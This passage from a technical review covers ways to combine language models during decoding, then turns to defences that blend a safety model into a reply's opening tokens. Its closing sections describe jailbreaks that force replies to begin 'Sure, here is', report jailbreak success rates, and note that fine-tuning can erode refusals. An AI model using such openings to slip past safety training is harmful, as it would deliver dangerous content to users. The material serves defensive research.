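The two procedures scored about the same, as the proof predicts, and both beat the better model on every test. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, since the researchers tried a range of weights and reported the best. Adding a third similar model mostly didn't help. Pairing a general model with a weaker mathematics model raised accuracy by about 3 points on GSM8K but lowered it slightly on ARC.

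The equivalence between averaging probabilities and switching models at random fails under greedy decoding. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 99% and the other gives it 30%, the average favours "yes", so greedy decoding always picks it. With random switching, the system writes "no" half the time, because "no" is the second model's top choice. The proof also does not cover averaged logits.

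### Learning when to hand over

Switching between models based on the text should work better than switching at random. *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models* (Shen, Lang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Co-LLM, in which a small model learns when an assistant model, usually larger or more specialised, should generate the next token.

At each step, the small model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers. Co-LLM adds a tiny component that multiplies each number by a learned weight, sums the results and converts the total into a probability d that the assistant should write the next token.

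Nobody has to label which tokens the assistant should write. Training maximises the probability of the correct next token under the mixture

P = (1 − d) × P_small + d × P_assistant.

Suppose the small model gives the correct token a probability of 10% and the assistant gives it 80%. The mixture then gives it 24% when d = 0.2 and 66% when d = 0.8. Training therefore raises d wherever the assistant predicts better and lowers it elsewhere. It also updates the small model's weights but leaves the assistant unchanged. To give d sensible starting values, Shen and colleagues first train it to be high where the assistant's top choice is correct and the small model's is not.

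At inference time, the assistant writes the next token whenever d exceeds a threshold. In one example, the models had to evaluate a³ · a² when a = 5. The small model alone answered 125, and the assistant alone, which had no instruction tuning, produced nothing useful. When the assistant wrote about 40% of the tokens, the pair reached the correct answer, 3,125.

The next table compares methods for combining Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. AlpacaEval measures the share of replies that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, and BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions.

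| Method | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MATH | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, fine-tuned | 69.3% | 34.5% | 7.6% | 33.0 |
| 70B, untuned | 11.6% | 13.5% | 2.1% | 30.8 |
| Random switching | 46.3% | 17.0% | 6.1% | 14.3 |
| Co-LLM | 71.9% | 45.0% | 15.1% | 36.5 |
| Proxy-tuning | 72.3% | 52.5% | 17.3% | 38.1 |
| 70B, fine-tuned | 78.6% | 52.5% | 11.7% | 35.5 |

Co-LLM beat both of the models it combines on all four tests. Random switching did worse than the fine-tuned small model on every test, but these tests used greedy decoding, so the result does not contradict Fu and colleagues.

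Proxy-tuning scored higher than Co-LLM throughout but used more compute, because it runs all three of its models for every token, whereas Co-LLM runs the large model only for the tokens it assigns to that model.

Co-LLM has a clearer advantage when the models come from different fields. Shen and colleagues combined Llama 2 7B with Llemma 34B, a model trained on mathematics. Co-LLM scored 43.5% on GSM8K, compared with 30.0% for proxy-tuning Llemma 34B with a pair of Llama models. Using a pair of small Llemma models instead raised the proxy-tuning score to 58.5%. The correction from a small pair seems to transfer well only when all the models had similar pretraining.

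Co-LLM has two main weaknesses. The best threshold varies from task to task, so the developer has to tune it on practice examples. A single bad token from the assistant can also ruin the rest of the output. In one case, a recipe's ingredients turned into an endless list of chopped herbs.

### Handing over when a model is unsure

Nudging (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) needs no training. It builds on the finding that fine-tuning mainly changes a small share of tokens, and tries to locate those tokens in advance. Fei, Razeghi and Singh found that a base model tends to be unsure at these tokens. In one test, when the base model's most likely token had a probability below 10%, it differed from the aligned version's choice more than 90% of the time.

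The method therefore uses a simple rule:

1. The large base model writes until the probability of its most likely token falls below a threshold, usually 30% or 40%.
2. A small aligned model writes the next word.
3. The base model continues from there.

At each handover, the small model also drafts a short continuation. If that draft reaches the end of the reply, the system adds the whole draft and stops. This avoids the endless repetition common in base models.

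The small model typically writes about 10% of the tokens. Many of these are openings or transitions, such as "Sure," or "So, let's", which lead the base model to work through a problem before answering. The table gives average accuracy on 11 knowledge and reasoning tests, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Method | Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | OLMo (7B and 1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
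| Large base model | 33.8% | 12.4% | 28.9% |
| Small aligned model | 42.5% | 55.7% | 31.3% |
| Nudging | 57.9% | 70.3% | 40.8% |
| Large aligned model | 56.7% | 74.4% | 39.2% |

Nudging did much better than either the base model or the small aligned model it combines, and it came close to or slightly exceeded the large aligned model. As in the proxy-tuning tests, the untuned base models are a weak baseline, so the gain over the small aligned models is better evidence that the two combined models complement each other. Using a larger base model helped a lot, but increasing the size of the small aligned model added little.

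On a smaller set of questions, nudging also beat averaging and proxy-tuning in all three model families. With Llama 2, it scored 58.0%, compared with 48.0% for averaging and 53.2% for proxy-tuning. An efficient version of nudging took only about 15% longer to run than the large model alone.

The rule fails when the base model is confidently wrong, because the small model is then never used. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that the rule depends on the base model's confidence being well calibrated. They also found that a safe small model made a base model's replies much safer, though a harmful one could make them less safe, as with proxy-tuning.

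### Switching between versions of one model

Alignment can weaken some of a model's skills, such as creative writing or recognising when it does not know an answer. *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* tries to recover these skills by combining three versions of the same 8B model, saved after pretraining, instruction tuning and alignment. In its method, Switch Generation, a small "switcher" language model reads the request and the reply so far, with labels showing which version wrote each part, and chooses a version to write the next 50 tokens.

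To create a training example for the switcher, the researchers:

1. generate part of a reply, choosing a version at random for each stretch of text;
2. have each version write one more stretch from that point;
3. complete each of the resulting texts 32 times, again switching at random, and score the results;
4. label the version whose stretch led to the best average score as the correct choice.

The labels therefore reflect how each choice affects the finished reply, not only whether the next token is right. With longer stretches, the switcher also interrupts each version less often and makes fewer decisions.

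The table compares the trained switcher with random switching and with whichever of the three versions did best on each test. PopQA consists of questions about facts of varying popularity, and the pluralism test measures how well replies represent different values.

| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | BBH | PopQA | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single version | 30.6 | 56.8 | 38.1 | 31.2 | 58.9 |
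| Random switching | 27.1 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 27.9 | 54.8 |
| Trained switcher | 39.2 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 37.7 | 53.2 |

The trained switcher beat the best single version on four of these five tests. It was the best method on 13 of the paper's 18 tests, with an average relative improvement of 12.9% over the alternatives. Merging the three versions' logits scored 9.1 on TruthfulQA, lower than any of the versions alone. The results in the table come from switchers trained separately for each task. A single switcher for all tasks scored lower on TruthfulQA, at 34.0.

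Switching also caused new mistakes. On three of the tests, it solved 10.7% of questions that no version solved alone, but failed on 8.2% that at least one version could solve. Generation also takes a lot of computing resources, because the system must keep three versions and a switcher loaded. Fine-tuning the aligned version on the combined system's replies kept about 58% of the improvement and used a quarter of the computing resources for inference.

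### The limits of choosing among fixed models

A switcher, like a router, cannot help at a point where every available model is wrong. In *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that the switcher should also contribute its own predictions.

In their formal argument, the value of a partial reply is the further reward it would earn if the best possible writer finished it. Suppose that after every possible partial reply, at least one model can write a next token that loses at most Δ in value. A switcher that always finds such a model then loses at most T × Δ over a reply of T tokens.

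This assumption is strong because it covers every partial reply, including ones with mistakes that never appear in the training data. Xiong and colleagues therefore considered a weaker assumption, which covers only partial replies that could still lead to a near-perfect result. They proved that no switcher can guarantee a good reply under this weaker assumption, even if some sequence of choices would produce one.

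The proof constructs a worst case with n models, in which only one sequence of model choices over the first half of the reply lets the models finish well. After any other sequence, they get almost no reward in the second half. The values don't show which sequence is right during the first half, because the best possible writer could still finish any of the partial replies well. A switcher that uses only these values has to guess, and for a reply of T tokens, its chance of guessing correctly in the worst case is at most 1 in n^(T/2). With three models and 20 tokens, that is 1 in 59,049.

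The theorem rules out a guarantee, but real models may not behave like the ones in the proof. The proof also limits the information available to the switcher. It excludes scores for replies that the models themselves finished, which Switch Generation uses in training.

FusionRoute's router picks one specialist model for each token and adds its own logits to that model's. Adding logits has a stronger effect than averaging them. In the yes-or-no example, it would raise the probability of "yes" from 87% to about 98%.

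The router is a full language model trained in two stages. In the first, it learns to predict text and to choose a specialist, and it learns the choice only from tokens on which the specialists disagree. In the second, it learns from pairs of better and worse replies while the specialists stay fixed. This second stage changes the router's logits most where the chosen specialist does not already favour the better reply.

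Xiong and colleagues tested FusionRoute with specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following. The table gives average scores on five tests. The last row is the average of the highest specialist score on each test.

| Method | Llama 3 (8B models) | Gemma 2 (2B models) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single specialist overall | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| One model fine-tuned on the same data | 53.6% | 39.4% |
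| Switching without the router's logits | 52.2% | 38.4% |
| FusionRoute | 56.6% | 42.6% |
| Best specialist for each test | 58.2% | 44.6% |

FusionRoute beat switching alone by about 4 points in both families. Some of that gain may come from its second training stage, which the switching-only version lacked. FusionRoute still scored lower in both families than a simple router would if it sent each test to the right specialist. With FusionRoute, nobody has to identify the right specialist in advance, but it runs two models for every token.

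The theory behind the added logits is also less conclusive than the argument against pure switching. It shows that FusionRoute's replies will be nearly optimal if the combined predictions are close to those of the best possible model, but that condition assumes much of what the method is supposed to achieve.

### Models with different vocabularies

All these methods have problems when the models use different vocabularies. Suppose two models both assign 60% probability to " world" as the next word and 40% to " there". The first has " world" as a single token, while the second splits it into " wor" and "ld". Averaging their next-token probabilities gives " world" 30%, " wor" 30% and " there" 40%. Greedy decoding would then pick " there", although " world" is more likely under both models. Averaging logits is no better, because each model lacks a token that the other uses.

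Switching can also go wrong if one model stops in the middle of a word. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* gives an example with OLMo 2 1B. After "Hello", the model gives the token " world" a probability of 3%. After "Hello wor", it gives "ld" only 0.05%, because its training text never split "world" that way. Co-LLM's training has a similar problem because it compares the two models' probabilities for the same token.

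Nudging avoids most of this by passing whole words between models. When Llama 2 7B Chat nudged Gemma 2 27B, the pair scored 65.3% on GSM8K, compared with 25.5% for the 7B model alone and 48.5% for Llama 2 70B Chat. Instead of passing words, Fu and colleagues map each model's predictions onto a shared vocabulary, but this can distort the predictions.

A more general solution is to combine predictions for the next byte. Computers store all text as bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* introduces ByteSampler, which converts a model's token predictions into byte predictions without retraining the model.

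Suppose the text so far ends in " wor". ByteSampler finds the tokens that could cover this ending, including those that run past it. If the only candidates are " world" at 3%, " work" at 1.5% and " worse" at 0.5%, it groups them by their next letter and scales the totals to add up to 100%. The next byte is then "l" with 60% probability, "k" with 30% and "s" with 10%. Another model can do the same with its own tokens, and the system can then average or subtract the two sets of predictions.

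A model's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, would split all but the last few bytes of a text in only one way, so ByteSampler has few possibilities to check. Correcting for a prompt that might end mid-word took an average of only 0.72 extra tokens of computation. Generating a whole reply byte by byte is much slower, since English averages about 4.5 characters per token in the paper's data. The method works only with open-weight models that use byte-pair encoding, the most common kind of tokeniser.

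The researchers used ByteSampler to average the next-byte probabilities of three small base models with different vocabularies: Qwen3 1.7B, OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3.2 1B.

| Test | Average of the three models | Best single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 88.1% | 97.4% | 97.8% |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 39.3% | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 28.8% | 32.7% | 34.7% |
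| LAMBADA (last word of a story) | 62.2% | 72.7% | 75.5% |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 78.0% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| TriviaQA | 45.6% | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| WikidataQA (completing facts) | 66.3% | 68.9% | 71.9% |

The ensemble beat the best individual model on five of the seven tests, though the differences on arithmetic and DROP are within the margin of error. The best individual model was Qwen on five tests and OLMo on the other two. Across all seven, the ensemble averaged 66.3% and Qwen, the best model overall, averaged 62.4%. Averaging therefore helped most by removing the need to choose one model for every kind of question.

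ByteSampler also allows proxy-tuning across model families. The researchers steered the Llama 3.1 8B base model with the difference between the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo 2 1B.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B base | OLMo 2 1B tuned | Llama steered by the OLMo pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, wins | 0.9% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| GSM8K | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| MMLU | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |

On open-ended instructions, the large model added nothing to the small tuned one. On MMLU, the base model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so much of its improvement probably came from learning to answer in the required form. The gain on GSM8K is more convincing because the prompt contained five worked examples and the base model could already solve more than half of the problems. The combination beat the better of its two models on GSM8K by 21.3 points. The researchers did not compare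 the combination with a directly tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

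## How collaboration compares with fine-tuning

A developer who wants to change a model's behaviour can often fine-tune that model directly instead of combining it with others. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard cheaper method, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If W is one of the grids of numbers that make up the network, LoRA replaces it with

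W + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain only 65,536 numbers between them, 0.4% as many. After training, the developer can add BA to W permanently, so the tuned model costs no more to run than the original.

| Method | Access to the large model | What the developer trains | Compute per reply | How to undo it |
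|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Weights | Every weight | Unchanged | Restore a saved copy |
| LoRA | Weights | An adapter | Unchanged | Remove the adapter |
| Proxy-tuning | Logits | A small model, or nothing | 1.2 times, for a 70B model with 7B helpers | Set α to 0 |
| Debate, five copies and two rounds | Replies | Nothing | At least 15 times | Ask for a single answer |

Collaboration is the quickest method to adjust, since an operator can change α between requests or swap in a different small expert. LoRA is also somewhat flexible, because an operator can keep several adapters for one model and load whichever suits the task. But an adapter fits only one set of weights. When a better large model comes out, the developer has to train a new adapter, whereas an existing pair of small models can steer the new model immediately if the vocabularies match.

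### The running cost of proxy-tuning

Proxy-tuning runs three models for every token. A 70B model and two 7B helpers together use 84 billion parameters per token, 1.2 times as many as the 70B model alone. With the same helpers, a 13B model's total is 27 billion, about 2.1 times what it uses alone. The table compares these ratios with the delays that Liu and colleagues measured. Its memory figures assume two bytes per parameter.

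| Model | Parameters per token | Compute | Measured time | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, tuned directly | 13 billion | 1 | 1 | 26 GB |
| 13B with two 7B helpers | 27 billion | 2.1 | 2.3 to 2.5 | 54 GB |
| 70B, tuned directly | 70 billion | 1 | 1 | 140 GB |
| 70B with two 7B helpers | 84 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 168 GB |

A 512-token reply from the 70B model took 88 seconds with proxy-tuning and 56 seconds without it. Most of the delay came from running the three models one after another. In a pilot test that ran them in parallel, proxy-tuning took about as long as a directly tuned model but used three GPUs instead of one. Each model also has to store its own intermediate results for the text so far, so memory use rises further in long conversations.

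Smaller helper models reduce the overhead. *DoubtLess* (2026) steers a 32B model with the difference between a 0.6B model's brief and verbose predictions. The two passes through the small model add about 4% to the compute per token. The steering also shortened the large model's reasoning by 31%, which saved more time than the extra passes added. The average time per problem fell from 156 to 119 seconds.

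### When direct tuning becomes cheaper

Tuning the large model costs more at the start but less on every request. Feng and colleagues estimate costs in *MoCo* by counting two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token a model processes and six for each token it trains on. Let L be the size of the large model, S the size of each helper and T the number of training tokens. Tuning the small model instead of the large one saves 6(L − S)T operations, and running the two helpers adds 4S operations per token. The total costs are equal after

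N = 1.5 × (L / S − 1) × T

tokens of use. For a 70B model with 7B helpers, N is 13.5 times the number of training tokens. For a 13B model, it is only about 1.3 times.

For their mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues trained on 7,473 GSM8K problems twice. If each problem and its solution take 250 tokens, T is about 3.7 million. The next table is also based on an assumed 500 tokens for each later request, including the reply.

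| Size of the tuning run | Requests before tuning the 70B model is cheaper | Requests before tuning the 13B model is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 million tokens | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 billion tokens | 27 million | 2.6 million |

These estimates favour proxy-tuning. If it takes 1.5 times as much compute to run as the large model alone, in line with the measured delays, the 100,000 requests fall to about 40,000. Using LoRA on the large model instead of full fine-tuning would reduce the 100,000 to about 64,000, because LoRA computes no updates for the frozen weights and so takes roughly four operations per parameter instead of six.

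Fine-tuning a large model requires more hardware as well as more arithmetic. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on four GPUs but used 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips for the 70B model. A developer without that kind of hardware may have to use a small helper, however many requests it handles. LoRA reduces this problem, since training so few numbers takes much less memory. Considering only computation and hardware, proxy-tuning suits short experiments, services with few users and behaviour that changes often.

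Closed weights do not always rule out direct tuning either, because a provider can train its model on a customer's data and host the result without releasing the weights. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a closed model, along with three open-weight ones. Where a provider offers this service for the model a customer wants, proxy-tuning is much less attractive, because it would have to work with the few log probabilities that the API returns. The customer still depends on the provider's prices and rules, and on the provider continuing to host the tuned model.

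### Comparisons using the same training data

*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* provides the most direct comparison between proxy-tuning and LoRA, with both methods trained on the same data for 11 tests of text classification, question answering and logical inference. The table gives average accuracy. "Jointly trained helper" is the paper's own version of proxy-tuning, described earlier.

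| Large model and helper | Untuned large model | Proxy-tuning | Jointly trained helper | LoRA on large model | Full tuning of large model | Full tuning of helper, used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13B and 7B | 55.9% | 84.9% | 86.9% | 85.8% | 88.6% | 85.3% |
| Mistral, 7B and 7B | 77.2% | 81.9% | 87.2% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3, 14B and 8B | 84.9% | 84.0% | 92.1% | 89.7% | 92.6% | 90.8% |
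| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B and 14B | 79.3% | 87.5% | 92.5% | 88.3% | 94.1% | 90.8% |

Ordinary proxy-tuning scored lower than LoRA with all four pairs. It also scored lower than the fully tuned helper alone, so adding the large model made the results worse. With Qwen3, it scored lower than the untuned large model. These tests need only short answers, so they barely measure a large model's advantage on long problems.

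The jointly trained helper did much better. It beat LoRA with three of the four pairs but never matched full tuning of the large model. To reduce the resources needed for training, the researchers obtained the large model's logits for only about 1.5% of the training examples. They estimated the rest with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts unknown values from known ones and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

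It is unclear how much the large model contributes, even in this version. The combination scored 1.3 to 1.7 points higher than the fully tuned helper with three model pairs, but 0.4 points lower with Mistral. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognise grammatical sentences, the method still worked well when it had the large model's logits for only 2 of the 8,551 training examples. The researchers suggest that errors in the estimates may help by stopping the small model from fitting its training data too closely.

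All the methods used the same training data, but they needed different amounts of compute at inference. Proxy-tuning used between 1.9 and 3 times as many parameters per token as the large model alone, and still performed worse than LoRA. Compute also differs in comparisons that favour collaboration. For example, FusionRoute got better results than a single fine-tuned model, but it runs two models at once. A fairer test would give the single model the same amount of inference compute, for example by letting it answer twice.

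### Using a group to produce training data

Fine-tuning and collaboration can also work together. In Multiagent Finetuning, Subramaniam and colleagues use a debate to produce training data, without needing the correct answers:

1. Three copies of a model answer each of 500 questions, then revise their answers after reading summaries of the others'.
2. A majority vote on the final answers decides which one to treat as correct.
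3. Each of three "generators" trains on the first answers from its own copy that match the majority.
4. Each of three "critics" trains on revisions that ended at the majority answer, including some that started from a wrong one.

At inference time, the generators answer first and the critics write the revisions. The next table gives accuracy on MATH problems from the three easiest of the benchmark's five difficulty levels.

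| Method | GPT-3.5 | Phi-3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model, one answer | 46.8% | 45.6% | 16.6% | 46.8% |
| Untuned copies in a debate | 55.7% | 53.4% | 18.2% | 51.6% |
| One model tuned on debate data, one answer | 48.9% | 50.2% | 17.2% | 48.8% |
| Copies of that tuned model in a debate | 56.8% | 56.8% | 19.2% | 52.4% |
| Separately tuned generators and critics | 60.6% | 58.8% | 22.5% | 57.4% |

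The tuned model on its own kept between 23% and 59% of the improvement from debate. Some of these differences are no larger than the margin of error, which is about 2 points for most of the scores. An untuned debate did better than one tuned model in all four columns, but it needed at least six model calls instead of one. The three debate rows are a fairer comparison because they had the same number of participants and rounds. Among them, tuning the models separately gave the best results, but it required training six models instead of one.

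Separate training also helped over repeated rounds. Over five rounds, Phi-3's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.0% and Mistral's from 22.5% to 28.2%. When Subramaniam and colleagues repeatedly retrained a single model on the debate data, its accuracy stopped improving after one round and then fell, and its answers became less varied.

In Sparta Alignment, as Feng and colleagues describe it in *MoCo*, models compete instead of debating. Two models respond to the same instruction, and the other models judge which response is better. Winning raises a model's reputation, which gives its later judgements more weight. The models then train on the pairs of winning and losing responses, as in ordinary preference alignment.

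In the *MoCo* tests with three specialised models, Sparta Alignment had an average score of 0.707, compared with 0.549 for the best single model. Instruction following improved most and coding rose from 0.553 to 0.789, while question answering and safety got slightly worse. With three general-purpose models, Sparta Alignment improved scores in all six areas tested. But the single models had no extra training, so the results do not separate the benefit of competition from the benefit of more fine-tuning.

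### Distilling a group into one model

Distillation trains a student model to imitate the output of a teacher. If the teacher is a group of models, the developer runs the group only to create the training data, and afterwards runs only the student. In the Switch Generation experiment, the student kept more than half of the group's improvement.

*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distils debates among five copies of a model into a student model. It gives priority to solutions in which a debater corrected an initial mistake after criticism. In its most reliable method, a reward model scores each step of the student's reasoning, and reinforcement learning favours highly rated steps. In a pilot study, training on final answers alone led to overfitting. Adding more solutions did not reliably help either, so the quality of the reasoning seems to matter more than the quantity.

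The students improved by an average of 4.8% and scored only slightly below the full debate. They gained most on mathematical reasoning and least on MedMCQA, a medical test that depends heavily on factual knowledge. Many of the students learned from debates between much larger models, so some of the improvement may come from the teachers' size rather than the debate.

Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) repeated the process in *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*. Several models collaborate, each trains on the group's replies, and the improved models collaborate again. Over three rounds, the individual models improved by an average of 8.0% and the groups by 14.9%.

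How much one model retains varies widely. The table gives results for groups that used LLM-Blender. The scores for individual models are averages over the three members. TableMWP contains mathematics problems about tables, and SciRIFF tests how well models use scientific papers.

| Test | One model before | One model after distillation | Original group | Group after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
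| TableMWP | 58.9 | 61.9 | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| SciRIFF | 51.8 | 54.4 | 56.8 | 59.0 |

On average, distillation closed about half of the gap to the original group on SciRIFF but only 15% of it on TableMWP. Individual models differed widely. In another experiment, which used debate, the best distilled model scored 84.3 on MATH and the improved group scored 80.1, but the group led on GPQA by 36.4 to 32.3. The group's advantage was greatest on BBH, where it scored 65.3 and the distilled models averaged 35.9. Developers therefore need to test the best distilled model on their own task before they stop using the group.

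### Does fine-tuning erase knowledge or weaken safety?

Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning damages a model's knowledge, based mainly on their TruthfulQA results. Their TriviaQA results are some evidence against this. When both methods were trained on the same trivia questions, direct tuning scored higher than proxy-tuning by 3.6 points at 13B and 0.4 at 70B. However, that test covers only the kind of knowledge the models were trained on, so it could not detect losses elsewhere.

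More recent experiments tested models on data they had not trained on. Luo and colleagues' student models improved by 1% to 3% on average on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 4% to 6% on familiar ones. Subramaniam and colleagues trained Mistral models on MATH and tested them on 100 GSM8K questions. These models beat the other methods, even though those had used GSM8K for training. Fine-tuning on reasoning problems therefore does not necessarily damage related skills, though these results don't rule out the loss of unrelated facts.

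Feng and colleagues worried that training every model in the single-multi loop on the same group replies would make the models too similar, so they trained each model on equal parts of the group's replies, the strongest member's replies and its own. This worked 4.67% better on average than training on the group's replies alone. It is a simple way for a model to keep its specialism, and it adds no computation at inference time.

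Loss of safety is a more serious concern, because a developer who tests a model only on its intended task may miss it. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) cite earlier work in which as few as 100 harmless training examples substantially reduced refusals. They tested three specialised models on 167 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The medical model refused 16.8%, the finance model 23.4% and the mathematics model 12.6%.

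Chawla and colleagues attribute these low rates to specialist training, but the comparison does not show how much refusal that training removed. They classify the medical and finance models as base models, which may never have had much safety training. Llama 3.1 8B, an untuned base model in the same experiment, refused only 15.0% of the requests, fewer than either specialist model. Showing that tuning reduced safety would require testing the same model before and after tuning.

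Proxy-tuning leaves the large model's weights unchanged, but a small expert that has become less likely to refuse would still pass that change on to the combined output. A developer can instead add a separate safety model during generation. The overhead of Chawla and colleagues' method for doing this is roughly 5 times by default and can be reduced to roughly 2 times.

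## Steering refusals and values during generation

A small, well-aligned model can make another model refuse harmful requests by influencing only the start of its replies. The system blends the two models' predictions for the first few tokens, and the model being steered then continues alone. This works because a reply that starts with "I'm sorry, but I can't" usually continues as a refusal.

### Why the first few tokens matter so much

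*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. An attacker who gets a model to begin with "Sure, here is" therefore avoids most of the training's effect. For the same reason, a defence may need to control only a few tokens.

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that during a successful jailbreak, "Sure" was by far the most probable first token of the reply, but words that begin a refusal, such as "I" and "Sorry", were still among the top candidates. The defence therefore only has to move one of these words from a few places down the list to the top.

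### SafeDecoding

To build the safety expert, Xu and colleagues asked the original model 36 harmful questions and used GPT-4 to keep only the answers that properly refused. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on those refusals with LoRA. At each of the first two tokens, the system lists the top candidates from both models, extending the lists until they have at least five tokens in common. It gives each shared token w the score

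p(w) + α × (e(w) − p(w)),

where p is the original model's probability, e is the expert's, and α is 3. After two tokens, the original model continues alone. The formula resembles the proxy-tuning equation, but it uses probabilities instead of logits, and the original model serves as both base and anti-expert.

Suppose the original model gives "Sure" 60% and "I" 20%, and the expert gives them 45% and 35%. "Sure" is more likely than "I" in both models. With α = 3, the combined scores are 0.60 + 3 × (0.45 − 0.60) = 0.15 for "Sure" and 0.20 + 3 × (0.35 − 0.20) = 0.65 for "I", so the reply begins with "I". Setting α above 1 exaggerates the effect of the safety training, so the expert only has to make a refusal somewhat more likely than the original model does.

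Six jailbreak methods succeeded in 40% to 100% of attempts on the chat model Vicuna 7B, but in only 0% to 9% with SafeDecoding. One of them, DeepInception, succeeded at least 88% of the time against each of six other defences and never against SafeDecoding. Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10, and its replies took 7% longer to generate. Llama 2 7B Chat was harder to attack even without SafeDecoding, and its MT-Bench score fell slightly more, from 6.38 to 6.07.

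Xu and colleagues also describe a failure they call rare, in which the model refuses and then agrees to help. It occurred in 31 of 250 replies (about 12%). Their attack success rates would miss such cases, because any reply containing a stock refusal phrase counts as safe. Separate harmfulness ratings by GPT-4 also fell sharply, so most of the improvement on Vicuna seems real.

### AlignBeam

SafeDecoding needs both models to have the same vocabulary, which is easy when one is a tuned copy of the other. AlignBeam (Chawla et al., June 2026) removes this restriction, so a developer can use one small safety model with main models from several families. Most of the paper's experiments use Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the safety model.

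The method translates between vocabularies by going through text. At each blended step:

1. The system takes the safety model's 50 most likely tokens and converts each one to ordinary text.
2. It splits that text into tokens with the main model's tokeniser.
3. If the result is a single token, its score is α times the safety model's probability plus (1 − α) times the main model's. The default α is 0.5.
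4. If the text becomes several tokens, the system drops it. This happens to about 12% of tokens when the models come from different families.
5. The system scales the remaining scores to add up to one.

If the main model gives "Sure" a probability of 70% and "I" 4%, and the safety model gives them 1% and 90%, the blended scores are 35.5% for "Sure" and 47% for "I". Even when α is zero, a token outside the safety model's top 50 cannot be chosen, however high a probability the main model gives it.

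AlignBeam begins three candidate replies, one from each of the three highest-scoring first tokens, and extends them with blended predictions. The blending normally covers six tokens. The main model then finishes all three replies alone, and a judge rates each for harm from 1 to 5. The system returns the reply with the lowest rating. The judge is another copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and does not score the published results.

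### Results over five pairs of models

Chawla and colleagues added AlignBeam to the medical, finance and mathematics models described earlier and to two general base models. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused with and without AlignBeam. Most prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench ask for something harmful directly, while those in WildJailbreak are longer and misleading, to hide the harmful request.

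| Main model | AdvBench | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% → 94.4% | 15.0% → 79.6% | 13.3% → 19.7% |
| Medical (MedLlama 3 8B) | 40.2% → 91.7% | 16.8% → 78.4% | 14.1% → 16.2% |
| Finance (Finance-Llama3 8B) | 29.6% → 94.8% | 23.4% → 79.6% | 42.7% → 33.2% |
| Mathematics (DeepSeek-Math 7B) | 11.2% → 80.6% | 12.6% → 63.5% | 11.5% → 15.0% |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 91.9% → 95.8% | 61.7% → 80.8% | 16.1% → 20.9% |
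| Average | 38.1% → 91.5% | 25.9% → 76.4% | 19.5% → 21.0% |

The improvement on direct requests was large for every model except Qwen3, which already refused most of AdvBench. It also carried over to a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, whose refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 16.4% to 87.3%.

A test of different blending lengths supports the idea that a response's safety depends on its opening. Llama 3.1 8B refused 30.4% of AdvBench prompts when the blend only picked the starting tokens, 92.7% with three blended steps and 97.3% with 20.

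On WildJailbreak, the average rose by only 1.5 points. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to harmful content that appears after the blended opening. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the mathematics model gained only 3.5 points even with 20 blended tokens. The small safety model may itself fail to recognise these prompts as harmful. A weak safety model can also make a better-trained one less safe. When the researchers added AlignBeam to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, the share of safe responses to WildJailbreak fell from 62.2% to 52.0%.

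Other researchers are trying to keep models safe further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order and pace of training, and reports that between positions 20 and 100, the resulting models suppress unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as models with standard preference training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. The model's internal state at those markers distinguishes harmful from harmless text much more clearly than its state at ordinary tokens, and the signal gets clearer as the reply goes on. A system could use this signal to stop a harmful reply that began harmlessly.

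### The cost in over-refusal and time

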